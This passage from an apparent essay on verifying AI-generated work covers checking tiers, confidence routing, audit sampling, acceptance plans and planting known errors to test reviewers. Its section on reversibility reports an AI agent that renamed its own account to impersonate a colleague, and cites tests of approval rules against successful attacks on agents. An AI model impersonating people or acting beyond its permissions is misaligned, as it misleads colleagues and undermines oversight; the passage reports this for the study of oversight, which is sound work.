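| 10 hours | 0.85% | 8.9 minutes |
| 100 hours | 0.083% | 20.5 minutes |
| 1,000 hours | 0.0083% | 32 minutes |

Each tenfold increase in the cost of an error adds about 11.5 minutes of checking. A firm therefore needs only a rough estimate of the damage, and three or four tiers are enough. The firm should be slower to move a class of outputs into the unchecked tier, because it first has to show that the error rate is below break-even. If the break-even rate is 0.85%, that takes about 350 audited drafts with no errors.

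The tiers should also reflect how long each check takes. Looking up whether a cited case exists takes about a minute, which can be worthwhile even for a low-stakes memo. Reading the case to see if it supports the argument may be worthwhile only for a court filing. If there are too few reviewers for all the worthwhile checks, they should prioritize the outputs where a check is expected to remove the most error. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) shows that this does the most good when the number of checks is fixed and each takes equal effort. The outputs to prioritize aren't always those most likely to be wrong, because a check removes little error if the checker is likely to be wrong too.

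The harm a mistake does depends largely on whether somebody can undo it. If an error takes 15 minutes to fix later and 10 to fix now, the break-even error rate in the example is 100%, so checking beforehand never saves time. Reversibility matters most for AI agents, which act for the user by editing files, sending messages or making payments. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) sorts their actions into reversible, compensable, pausable and irreversible, and recommends more evidence and independent review before actions that are harder to repair. It assesses reversibility by consequences, since restoring a file on one computer does not recall a version that customers have already downloaded.

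The same action can be easy to undo one day and impossible to undo another. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rates 536 agent tools on a five-level reversibility scale. In its experiments with files and databases, recovery depended on whether somebody had saved the earlier state and on what had changed since. The paper also tests a rule that asks for approval according to reversibility. In 29 recorded runs where an attack had succeeded, this rule stopped the relevant action every time, while a simpler rule that only separates reading from writing stopped it 18 times. The reversibility rule added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The test used attacks rather than ordinary mistakes, but the small number of extra requests is encouraging for catching either.

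An "undo" button alone is a poor reason to put an output in a low tier, because somebody has to notice the mistake first and undoing it may not be enough. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model trace the original error in 95 failed agent runs. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through and surfaced much later. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. In a separate example, an agent that needed to question a colleague called Alex Turner renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. Resetting the agent would have left the account renamed.

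### Sending uncertain outputs to people

Tiers treat all outputs of one type alike, but some client briefs are more likely to be wrong than others. Confidence routing tries to pick those out. The AI system gives each output a confidence score, the firm accepts outputs above a threshold, and people review the rest. Overall reliability is then

(share accepted × accuracy of accepted outputs) + (share reviewed × accuracy after review)

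Raising the threshold sends more work to reviewers. This improves reliability if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and if reviewers do better than the system on the cases they get.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Sixteen AI systems answered each question and stated their confidence as a percentage. The team chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To pass, a system and its reviewers had to show with 95% confidence that they would get at least 76% of cases right.

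On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. Reaching the target required human review of 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. The reported figures imply that about 84% of its unreviewed answers were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have thought the two systems equivalent, even though GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review.

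Chatrath and colleagues plot the share of cases sent to people against the reliability target, with one curve per system. A lower curve means less review for the same target. Comparing systems at a single target, rather than across the whole curve, can mislead. At the 76% target, Qwen-3.7-Plus needed 61.9% review and MiniMax-M3 needed 33.9%, although they were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to correctness. Qwen needed more review because it used few distinct confidence values, so the nearest threshold that met the target overshot it by 11 points.

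The curves also can't rise above 90% reliability at any threshold, because the study assumed that people would resolve 90% of the cases they received. To reach a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to people. The assumption matters because no human reviewed anything in the study. Sonnet 5 would still have passed with reviewers who resolved 68% of their cases, but GPT-5.4 needed 80.5%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, accounts for reviewer error and limited review time when choosing the threshold. It recommends measuring how often reviewers accept the machine's errors and how often they change correct outputs.

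Routing may make those reviewers more attentive, since it concentrates errors in their queue and people find common targets more easily than rare ones. However, errors in outputs that never reach them go uncaught. In the half of cases where each system was most confident, 16% to 26% of answers were wrong. Gemini models stated 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, so no confidence threshold could separate the right answers from the wrong ones in those cases. These questions were hard, and most office work has lower error rates. But using the figures in Lijo's example, accepting outputs that are wrong 16% of the time makes sense only if a missed error takes up less than about 41 minutes.

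Agreement between several AI systems can mislead in the same way. *Selective Verification* models nine AI workers that vote on an answer and occasionally fail for a shared reason. In its harshest setting, each worker is wrong 20% of the time in ordinary cases and 90% of the time in the 10% of cases with a shared failure. The majority is then wrong in about 21% of five-to-four votes and 24% of unanimous ones. A firm that sent only the close votes to people would miss the unanimous votes, which are wrong more often. Whichever signal it uses, the firm has to check a random sample of the outputs it accepts, because it has no other way to find confident errors.

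### Limiting the volume

All of these methods assume that people have enough time for the checks assigned to them. A reviewer who spends 8.9 minutes on each of forty drafts a day needs about six hours. If the firm triples the drafts to 120 and gives her no more time, she has three minutes for each. With a 5% error rate, the escape rate rises from 0.85% to 2.8%, and the number of escaped errors rises from one every three days to more than three a day.

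Naito concludes from this kind of arithmetic that institutions should limit what enters review, and do so without judging whether any of it is correct. An earlier paper, *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), argues that human oversight becomes nominal once AI output exceeds what people can process, and that AI use must shrink in fields where errors can cause large losses. *Flow-by-Flow* turns this into a design for institutions such as patent offices and journals, where anybody can submit and mistakes have serious consequences. On this view, screening submissions with AI wouldn't solve the problem, because somebody accountable would then have to verify the screening.

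The design caps the total load at what human examiners can handle and limits how much each identified person may submit. A program estimates the work in each submission by counting things such as pages, claims and references, dividing each count by a typical value, and multiplying the results. A patent application with twice the usual number of each scores eight. Anyone whose submission scores above a threshold has to give up time, for example by having a verified person wait. People still judge the content, but they receive only as many submissions as they can examine properly. The proposal doesn't cover work that a machine can verify.

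Making applicants wait has considerable drawbacks. In one version, a submission at eight times the threshold requires sixteen hours of waiting. Waiting is hardest for people who have disabilities, low incomes or a long way to travel, while a rich company can pay others to wait. Applicants can also rewrite their submissions to lower the score, which language models make easy. When the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

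Even in Naito's own simulation, the full design delays overload by a median of only three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. That advantage disappears if applicants learn to beat the score within about six years. Limits on submissions per person are more reliable. In fast-growing fields, they delay overload longer than stronger supervision alone in about 80% of simulated cases. These results all depend on assumed growth rates, because nobody has tried the design.

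A firm that generates its own drafts can limit volume far more easily, without identity checks or queues, by not producing drafts that nobody has time to check. With a 5% error rate and ten hours lost per missed error, an unchecked draft wastes 30 minutes on average, so it is worth producing only if it saves more than that.

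## Estimating the error rate by sampling and audit

To use the break-even error rate, a firm needs to know how often its AI system is wrong. It can estimate this from a random audit sample, but not from reviewers' corrections.

### Drawing the sample

A thorough audit can take a lot of work. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes the audits used in SNAP, the US food-assistance program. State auditors check a random sample of households every month by rereading the case files, interviewing the participants again and collecting new information about their circumstances. By comparison, experienced caseworkers in one state needed less than five minutes to check the income section of a case before payment. An auditor who spends five minutes per case will probably miss the same errors as the caseworkers.

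The selection has to be random because hand-picked cases give a different result. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports that, for one type of prompt, an automated scorer was right 66.7% of the time when it marked a problem in a set of hard cases, and 95.8% of the time (23 of 24) in a representative sample. Similarly, a firm that audits only the drafts its clients complained about will think its AI system is much worse than it is.

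A small sample gives an imprecise estimate of the error rate. If an auditor finds two errors among 500 approved outputs, the best estimate of the error rate is 0.4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 1.4%. Measuring a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 audits. The total number of outputs matters much less, so a firm that produces 100,000 a year needs only slightly more audits than one that produces 10,000.

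### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor examines n outputs and finds nothing wrong. The error rate may still be above zero, but it can't plausibly be very high. If the true rate were p, the chance of n correct outputs in a row would be (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a sample of n outputs contains no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Thirty clean outputs show that the error rate is probably below 9.5%, and 300 show that it is probably below 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons when some were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations.

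A firm can also use the rule to work out how many error-free audits it needs before it stops checking. Showing that the error rate is below q takes about 3/q error-free audits. For the break-even rate of 0.85% in Lijo's example, the exact formula gives 352 audits. A firm that wants to allow for one error has to plan for about 560.

Good systems often fail this test. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, well below break-even, has only a 17% chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 70%. After one failed audit, a firm doesn't yet have the evidence to stop checking, but it shouldn't conclude that the system will always need it.

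The rule also requires independent outputs with a constant chance of error, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* states. Three hundred citations from ten briefs don't meet this condition, because whatever made the AI system invent one citation in a brief may have made it invent several. The firm's sample is closer to ten separate cases than to 300. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, uses the rule of three to calculate an upper limit of about 2.1% but, for this reason, does not rely on it. Auditing one citation from each of 300 briefs would avoid the problem, though it would take longer.

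### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Factories often only need to decide whether to accept a particular delivery of parts. In acceptance sampling, an inspector examines a random sample of n items and accepts the whole batch if no more than c of them are defective. A firm could apply the same rule to a month of AI drafts before sending them out.

*What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines the two risks that the choice of n and c must balance. The *producer's risk* is the chance of rejecting a batch that meets the quality level the parties agreed on. The *consumer's risk* is the chance of accepting a batch with an unacceptably high defect rate. With AI drafts, the producer is whoever runs the system and the consumer is whoever relies on its work.

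The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a plan for a batch of 1,000 items, with an acceptable defect rate of 1% and an unacceptable rate of 5%. The inspector examines 134 items and accepts the batch if three or fewer are defective.

| Share of the batch that is wrong | Chance of accepting it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 96.6% |
| 2% | 73% |
| 3% | 41% |
| 5% | 7.8% |

The producer's risk is therefore 3.4% and the consumer's risk 7.8%. At error rates between the two agreed rates, whether a batch is accepted depends largely on chance. A firm that would be unhappy sending out drafts with a 2% error rate shouldn't use this plan, since it accepts almost three-quarters of batches with that rate.

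Sampling in two stages saves some work. The inspector examines 88 items, accepts the batch if at most one is defective and rejects it if four or more are. If two or three are defective, she examines another 88 and accepts the batch if the two samples contain at most four defective items in total. The risks are about the same or slightly lower, and for a batch with 1% defective she examines only about 106 items on average.

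In many factories, inspectors then check every item in a rejected batch and replace the bad ones. If they find all the defects, the plan above keeps the long-run average at or below about 1.3% defective, however bad the incoming batches are. That guarantee doesn't apply to AI drafts, because the full check is the same imperfect review as before. If 5% of a rejected batch is wrong and reviewers catch 70% of the errors, 1.5% is still wrong.

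Inspectors can also adjust the plan to a supplier's record. The US military developed such schemes in the Second World War to avoid examining every piece of ammunition, and civilian standards still use them. For batches of 1,201 to 3,200 items and an acceptable defect rate of 1.5%, normal inspection samples 125 items and allows five defects. Tightened inspection also samples 125 but allows only three defects, so a batch with 3% defective items passes 48% of the time instead of 83%. In the simplest scheme, inspectors switch to the tightened plan after a rejected batch and return to normal after an accepted one.

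A supplier with a good record can earn reduced inspection, which checks only 50 items per batch. The batch passes with two or fewer defective items and fails with five or more. With three or four it passes, but normal inspection resumes. A batch with 3% of its items defective passes 98% of the time, so reduced inspection relies on the supplier's process staying as it was and gives hardly any protection if quality falls.

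### When the model, prompt or task changes

*Attribute Sampling Plans* quotes a definition of a batch as items made under uniform conditions. A machine that stamps metal parts may come close to that for months, but an AI system may not, because its owner can change the model, the prompt or the kind of work it does. Any of these changes can suddenly change the error rate, and audits done before the change describe only the old process.

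The firm may not know about the change. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent hourly requests to 189 services that give customers access to language models, and looked for shifts in the probabilities the models gave to possible next words. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes affecting 29 services. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two replied that they couldn't share details, and one of those added that it made changes regularly. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that a provider's customers may not be using the model described in its published evaluation.

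A firm still needs new audits when it moves to a better model. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared old and new versions of several models on six benchmarks. Even when an update raised average accuracy, the new version could get questions wrong that the old one had answered correctly. No single measure, including the new model's confidence, reliably predicted these errors. A firm therefore can't limit its new audit to the outputs that an update is likely to have broken.

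The safest response to a known change is to reset the count of clean audits to zero and return to tightened inspection. This is hard for firms with few outputs. A firm that produces forty drafts a day and audits 5% of them needs 176 working days to complete 352 audits, and the model may well have changed by then. It may never be able to show that checking is unnecessary unless it accepts a looser limit or audits far more of its drafts.

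Regression testing, or rerunning old tasks with known answers after each update, gives an earlier warning. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that earlier work recommends it, and that providers rarely disclose what an update made worse. But a fixed set of tests can't reveal errors in kinds of work it doesn't include. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a way to audit generative AI, makes the general point that an audited rate applies to the population the auditor sampled. A firm can't learn the error rate on new tasks by sampling more of the old ones.

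### Sampling some outputs more heavily

Error rates also differ between kinds of work. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) examined a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. A simple random sample might contain only a few outputs from the worst category.

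Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the outputs into groups, or strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. Suppose 9,000 of a firm's 10,000 outputs are routine letters and 1,000 are contract summaries. An auditor examines 200 of each and finds one wrong letter (0.5%) and ten wrong summaries (5%). Dividing the 11 errors by the 400 audits gives 2.75%, which is far too high, because summaries are half of the sample but only a tenth of the work. To correct for this, the firm weights each rate by that group's share of all outputs:

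0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95%

If summaries later grow to 30% of the work, the same calculation gives 1.85%. The firm can update its estimate this way without another audit, as long as neither rate has changed.

The best way to divide the audits depends on what the firm wants to estimate. In this example, auditing about 300 letters and 100 summaries gives the most precise estimate of the overall error rate. If the firm wants to estimate its total loss instead, and a wrong summary costs ten times as much as a wrong letter, the best split is about 90 letters and 310 summaries. Weighting the sample by risk doesn't distort the result, as long as the firm reverses the weighting when it calculates the estimate.

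Auditors can group answers by the AI system's own confidence, even if its percentages are wrong. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on up to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, of which it answered 80.5% correctly. With 200 audited answers, sampling each confidence group in proportion to its size gave a typical error in the estimate of 2.46 percentage points. Sampling equal numbers from each group raised that error to 4.56 points, because many audits were used on small groups that barely affected the total. The theoretically best split, which requires knowing the answers in advance, gave an error of 2.41 points, so sampling in proportion to size is a good default.

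Reweighting cannot correct for outputs that had no chance of being sampled, so the sample has to include some high-confidence outputs and some that reviewers have already approved. For the same reason, lawyers sample the documents that a search has set aside as irrelevant. Planted errors can help measure how many mistakes reviewers catch, but only for the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant.

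*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines targeted checks with random ones. An auditor examines every output with confidence below a threshold, plus a random share of the rest, say 5%. Each error found in the random share counts as 20 errors, because the auditor had a one-in-twenty chance of seeing it.

The threshold then changes with the audit results. Suppose the firm is willing to let 10% of the AI system's errors escape audit. Each error found in the low-confidence group lowers the threshold by a tenth of a step, and each error found in the spot checks raises it by 17 steps, which sends more work to the auditor. These changes balance when the auditor finds 170 low-confidence errors for every one in the spot checks. That one error represents 20 in the high-confidence group, 19 of which went out unaudited. The total is therefore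 190 errors, of which 19, or 10%, escaped audit.

This method's guarantee holds even if the model changes partway through, so it suits AI systems better than a factory plan does. But the guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With 5% spot checks, the share of errors that escape could still differ from the target by 20 percentage points or more after 100 errors, which is a full year's errors for a firm with 10,000 outputs a year and a 1% error rate. Gibbs and colleagues therefore offer a version that limits the escape rate instead. Its margin after 10,000 outputs is about 0.2 points, plus a term that depends on the step size. Both versions assume that the auditor never makes a mistake.

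### Correcting for the auditor's mistakes

Auditors miss errors and raise false alarms, just as reviewers do. The share of outputs that an auditor marks as wrong is therefore a mixture:

observed rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' work.

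Suppose an auditor catches 90% of errors, raises a false alarm on 1% of correct outputs, and marks 2% of her sample as wrong. The true error rate is (2 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 1.1%. About half of the outputs she marked were correct. The result depends heavily on her false alarm rate, which is hard to measure. If it is 1.5% instead of 1%, the corrected error rate falls to 0.6%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) bases such a correction on little evidence. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On a test set of 164 pairs, it recognized 61 of the 70 similar ones and raised three false alarms on the other 94, or 3.2%. The paper subtracts this 3.2% from every observed rate and sets any negative result to zero. With only three false alarms, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. The correction may be good enough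 for measuring something common, but an auditor with the same false alarm rate could not tell whether 0.5% or 1.5% of AI drafts are wrong.

The simplest remedy is for a second person to check every error the auditor reports. With few errors to check, this takes little work, and it removes most false alarms. The firm then only has to divide the confirmed error rate by the auditor's catch rate to estimate the true error rate.

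Missed errors are harder to deal with, especially when the auditor is another AI system. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that recognized only about a fifth of the known types of defect in AI agents handling customers' transactions. If such a judge reports that 10% of outputs are defective, the true figure could be between 29% and 56%, depending on how often it raises false alarms. The paper treats these numbers as a rough illustration. Its firmer conclusion is that a report of no defects from such a judge gives almost no information about how many there are.

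People also have to label a set of outputs to measure the AI judge's catch rate and false alarm rate, and they could have spent that time auditing the original outputs. Choi and colleagues compared the two uses of people's time for 56 pairings of an AI system with an AI judge, and the judge saved human work in only six. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, but it was too likely to accept wrong ones, and measuring its mistakes well enough would have taken about four times as many human labels as a direct audit. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that when the catch rate and the false alarm rate are close together, the denominator in the formula is small, so any mistake in measuring them has a large effect on the result.

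### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Two people who check the same outputs separately can estimate the number of errors without a perfect auditor. Suppose Anna finds 12 errors, Ben finds 10, and eight are the same. Ben caught eight of Anna's 12, or two-thirds. If he catches two-thirds of all errors, his 10 imply a total of 15:

12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together they found 14 different errors (12 + 10 − 8), so about one remains. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of animals in a population. They mark the animals they catch on one day, then count how many marked ones are in a second catch.

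With numbers this small, the estimate is sensitive to chance. If Anna and Ben had only six errors in common, the estimated total would be 20, and four would remain undetected.

The larger problem is that the formula assumes all errors are equally easy to find. If the outputs also contain ten omissions that neither Anna nor Ben could have found by reading, the estimate is still 15, although the true total is 25. Two reviewers trained from the same manual will tend to find and miss the same errors, so their large overlap makes the review look more complete than it is. If Anna concentrates on figures and Ben on citations, their small overlap can make the estimate too high.

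*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several versions of this method on eight software requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects and six to eight inspectors. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was both reliable and typically within 20% of the true number, and the best version for three inspectors was typically 27% too low. Few firms will pay four people to read the same AI draft. With two readers, the estimate is more useful as a minimum, so an estimate that many errors remain is believable, but an estimate of one remaining error is only weak evidence that the draft is nearly free of errors.

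### Errors that leave no trace in the file

In food assistance, reviewers can't find some errors from the case file alone, such as a job that the applicant never mentioned and that doesn't appear in any document. Chohlas-Wood's November 2026 simulation tests how much this matters when AI helps decide what to check.

From October 2027, US states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of their SNAP benefits. This rate is the money a state overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits. In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) start at or above 6%. Each can have experienced staff check cases before payment, and Chohlas-Wood compares three ways to direct those staff.

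In the first approach, a statistical model ranks cases by risk and staff search the riskiest for errors. Checking each part of a case takes ten minutes, and staff have a 50% chance of correcting any error there. In the second, an AI system reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, including 80% of the errors visible in the file. Staff spend five minutes on each flag and correct 80% of the real errors among them. In the third, which combines the two, staff check all the flags and then search the unflagged cases in order of risk.

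| Method | Jurisdictions brought below 6%, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Risk ranking only | 25 |
| AI flags only | 19 |
| AI flags, then search of unflagged cases | 26 |

AI flags alone did worst because staff never looked for errors that weren't visible to the AI system. Making the system flag every visible error only raised the number from 19 to 21. Giving it information from outside the file, such as undisclosed income, raised the number to 27. The flags were still useful, because risk ranking alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combined method when both reached the target.

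Under the combined method, staff checked only the flag in a flagged case, which is one reason the District of Columbia stayed above 6%. When Chohlas-Wood had them search the rest of each flagged case too, all 27 jurisdictions got below 6%, though usually at a higher cost.

These results depend on assumed rates of detection and correction, because nobody has yet shown that AI can find SNAP errors this well. The errors are real, and Chohlas-Wood could tell which ones the AI system could not detect because the federal audits record the cause of each. Those audits select households at random and interview them again. If the auditors had only reread the files that looked suspicious, the data would be missing most of the undisclosed jobs, and AI flags would have looked much more effective than they are.

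## Planting known errors to test reviewers

An audit is a slow way to learn how many errors reviewers miss. With an error rate of 1% and a catch rate of 70%, an auditor has to re-examine about 330 approved outputs to find one missed error, and she has to be better at finding errors than the reviewer was. It is quicker to plant known errors in the queue and count how many the reviewer finds. A useful estimate requires about 80 errors, which takes 40 working days if two are planted each day. At forty drafts a day, it would take 200 working days for the reviewer to come across that many real errors.

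Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe a system that adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Some forensic laboratories use blind proficiency testing, in which analysts receive made-up cases that look like real ones.

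### How to plant an error

The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, grew out of a notorious public failure of justice, according to *Science, evidence, law, and justice*. It began blind testing in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure in enough detail for another organisation to copy it.

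The laboratory's Quality Division runs the program. It is separate from the sections it tests and reports to top management. Before making any samples, the division studied real casework to learn what evidence the police usually send, how they package it and how they word their requests. Each made-up case gets an invented suspect, a Houston street address and a real police case number. The division records the expected answer before submitting the case.

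A firm could do the same with AI drafts. Someone outside the review team would take a thoroughly checked draft and change one thing, such as replacing this year's revenue with last year's or deleting the patient's allergies. Errors found in past audits are even better to plant, because nobody has to guess what real errors look like. Houston's drug analysts easily recognized samples bought from a supplier, so their laboratory likewise began using real drugs that the police were about to destroy.

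The planted errors have to be the same kinds of errors as the real ones. When Wolfe and colleagues mixed common and rare targets, people still missed about half of the rarest. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites later experiments in which people found a rare tool more often if other tools appeared frequently, but a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. A firm that plants only invented citations shouldn't expect its reviewers to get better at noticing figures from the wrong year, and it won't find out how many of those they miss.

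A second person should check the planted errors, because some turn out not to be errors. One of Houston's preparers accidentally contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine. The analyst reported both drugs, which was correct but didn't match the answer key.

Houston aims for made-up cases to equal 5% of each section's monthly casework. In 2018 that meant 30 drug cases, 14 toxicology cases and only one firearms case a month. At one a month, collecting 80 cases would take almost seven years. A small team may need a higher rate or have to settle for a rough estimate.

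Houston's analysts know that the program exists but not which cases belong to it. I would likewise tell reviewers that some errors are planted, but not which ones, because they are likely to find out about the test anyway and a secret test is harder to defend.

The last step is to remove the planted error. This is easy at airports because the weapon exists only on the screen. The Houston laboratory has to keep its invented suspects out of real police databases. It enters volunteers' fingerprints under false names in the local database only. It uses property and nonviolent crimes for these tests because its examiners don't search the state or federal databases for those. For DNA, the laboratory keeps an internal list of staff and purchased profiles so that it doesn't upload them to the national database.

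The safest way to test reviewers of AI drafts is to plant the error in a copy, then release the original with the reviewer's corrections of any real errors. Suppose a firm with 10,000 outputs a year plants 500 errors and its reviewers miss 150 of them. If the firm fails to remove one in a hundred of those missed errors before release, one or two planted errors a year will reach a client, in addition to about 30 real ones. That may be tolerable for memos but not for prescriptions. If an AI agent acts as soon as a reviewer approves, for example by making a payment, the test should run on a dummy account.

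### Estimating how many errors remain

Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, suggested in the early 1970s that planted errors could also be used to estimate how many real ones are left in a program. Suppose somebody plants 20 errors, and a reviewer finds 15 of them along with six real errors. She found three-quarters of the planted errors. If she also found three-quarters of the real ones, there were eight to begin with:

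6 × 20 / 15 = 8

Two real errors therefore remain. The calculation is the same as for Anna and Ben, or for the biologists' marked animals, except that the person who planted the errors knows exactly how many they planted.

The estimate assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. If the planted errors were easier and the reviewer found only half of the real ones, there were 12 real errors and six remain. Even if the assumption holds, chance makes the estimate imprecise. Catching 15 of the 20 planted errors is consistent with a true catch rate from about 51% to 91%, which would put the number of real errors between roughly seven and 12.

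A firm can test whether planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones by comparing the catch rate for planted errors with an estimate for real errors, based on audit samples taken before and after review. If reviewers catch 75% of planted errors but the audit estimate for real errors is 50%, the planted ones are too easy. The audit estimate will be rough, but a gap that large should show up eventually.

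### What airports and laboratories have found

Riz à Porta and colleagues found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the weapons shown to them through threat image projection. Earlier studies reported detection rates of about 80% and 90%.

Those rates probably overstate how well screeners detect real weapons, because some of the images look fake. At least 12 of 51 screeners rated each image in a sample of 600. The sample included extra images that screeners had missed, and after correcting for this, Riz à Porta and colleagues calculated that 34% of images were unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere a terrorist would be unlikely to put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Of the images showing loose items in a tray, 65% were unrealistic, compared with 8% of those showing bags.

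This can explain only part of the 88%. Even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the realistic ones. But the realistic images could still be easier to spot than real threats, and a screener who has learned to look for odd-looking pictures is practising the wrong skill. The scores do seem useful for comparing screeners, since those who do better on projected weapons also do better on a separate certification test.

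Houston's results look even better. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 made-up cases, all satisfactorily. They knew that 40 of these were tests and worked out that another 51 were, which leaves 810 that they completed without knowing. By the rule of three, no failures in 810 cases puts the failure rate below about 0.4%, assuming that the cases were independent and similar to real ones.

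*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 cases in which examiners judged whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. To keep track of the right answers, the laboratory marked items with ultraviolet ink that the examiners couldn't see. The examiners never declared a false match or wrongly ruled one out. But they answered "inconclusive" for 31% of the true matches and 74% of the true non-matches, and the program generously counted those answers as satisfactory.

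Examiners had good reasons to give inconclusive answers. The laboratory deliberately included damaged bullets and guns that leave poor marks, and an examiner who can't tell should say so. Someone reviewing AI output may also respond to a planted error by passing the draft to a colleague or writing "please check", and the firm has to decide in advance whether that counts as catching it. Planted errors can be too hard as well as too easy. Neuman and colleagues warn that the rate of inconclusive answers on their difficult cases may not match the rate in ordinary work.

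Some of the most useful findings came from cases that counted as successes. In one, the police form had a ticked box requesting fingerprint work on the packaging, but both the supervisor and the analyst who was supposed to check for it missed it. The drug result was right, but the fingerprint request was lost, so the laboratory added a third check. In another, an analyst extracted only some of the text messages from a phone, and the laboratory rewrote its instructions. An ordinary proficiency test, in which an analyst receives a labelled sample to measure, would probably not have revealed the missed box.

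People also do better when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study that sent laboratories both declared and disguised test samples. The laboratories made more false-positive and more false-negative errors on the disguised ones.

### Whether planting improves detection

The evidence on whether planting errors makes people better at finding real ones comes from experiments on the prevalence effect. The airport and Houston figures can't show this, because neither set compares similar staff with and without planted errors.

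Wolfe's group published the best-known experiments in 2007. Volunteers practised on 300 simulated luggage X-rays, half of which contained a weapon. They then searched 1,000 images without feedback, and only 2% of these contained a weapon. The experimenters interrupted this search with ten bursts of 40 images. In each burst, half the images contained a weapon, and volunteers learned whether each answer was right.

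*Curing the Prevalence Effect in Visual Search* (2010), a conference abstract from the same group, reports that people missed 45% of the rare weapons without bursts and 21% with bursts and feedback, close to the 18% they missed when weapons were common. The feedback had to be confined to the bursts. In an earlier version that used bursts alone, people adjusted quickly when weapons became common and went back just as quickly when they became rare again. This fits the finding of Caruso and colleagues that feedback after every answer goes with a larger shift in threshold. Repeated confirmation that no weapon was present can teach people that weapons are rare.

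False alarms rose as well, and people were no better at telling weapons from harmless objects, so the bursts had mainly lowered their threshold for objecting. Two later studies were more encouraging. One tested laboratory staff screening for cervical cancer, and the other was *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013). According to Chen and Howe, bursts improved sensitivity in both studies, as well as lowering the threshold.

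Bursts also take a lot of time. The 2007 experiment used 200 extra targets to help people find about 20 rare ones. A reviewer who reads forty drafts a day would spend a full day on test drafts after every two and a half days of real work. Spacing the bursts further apart may not help, because Chen and Howe say the effect wears off within a few dozen images.

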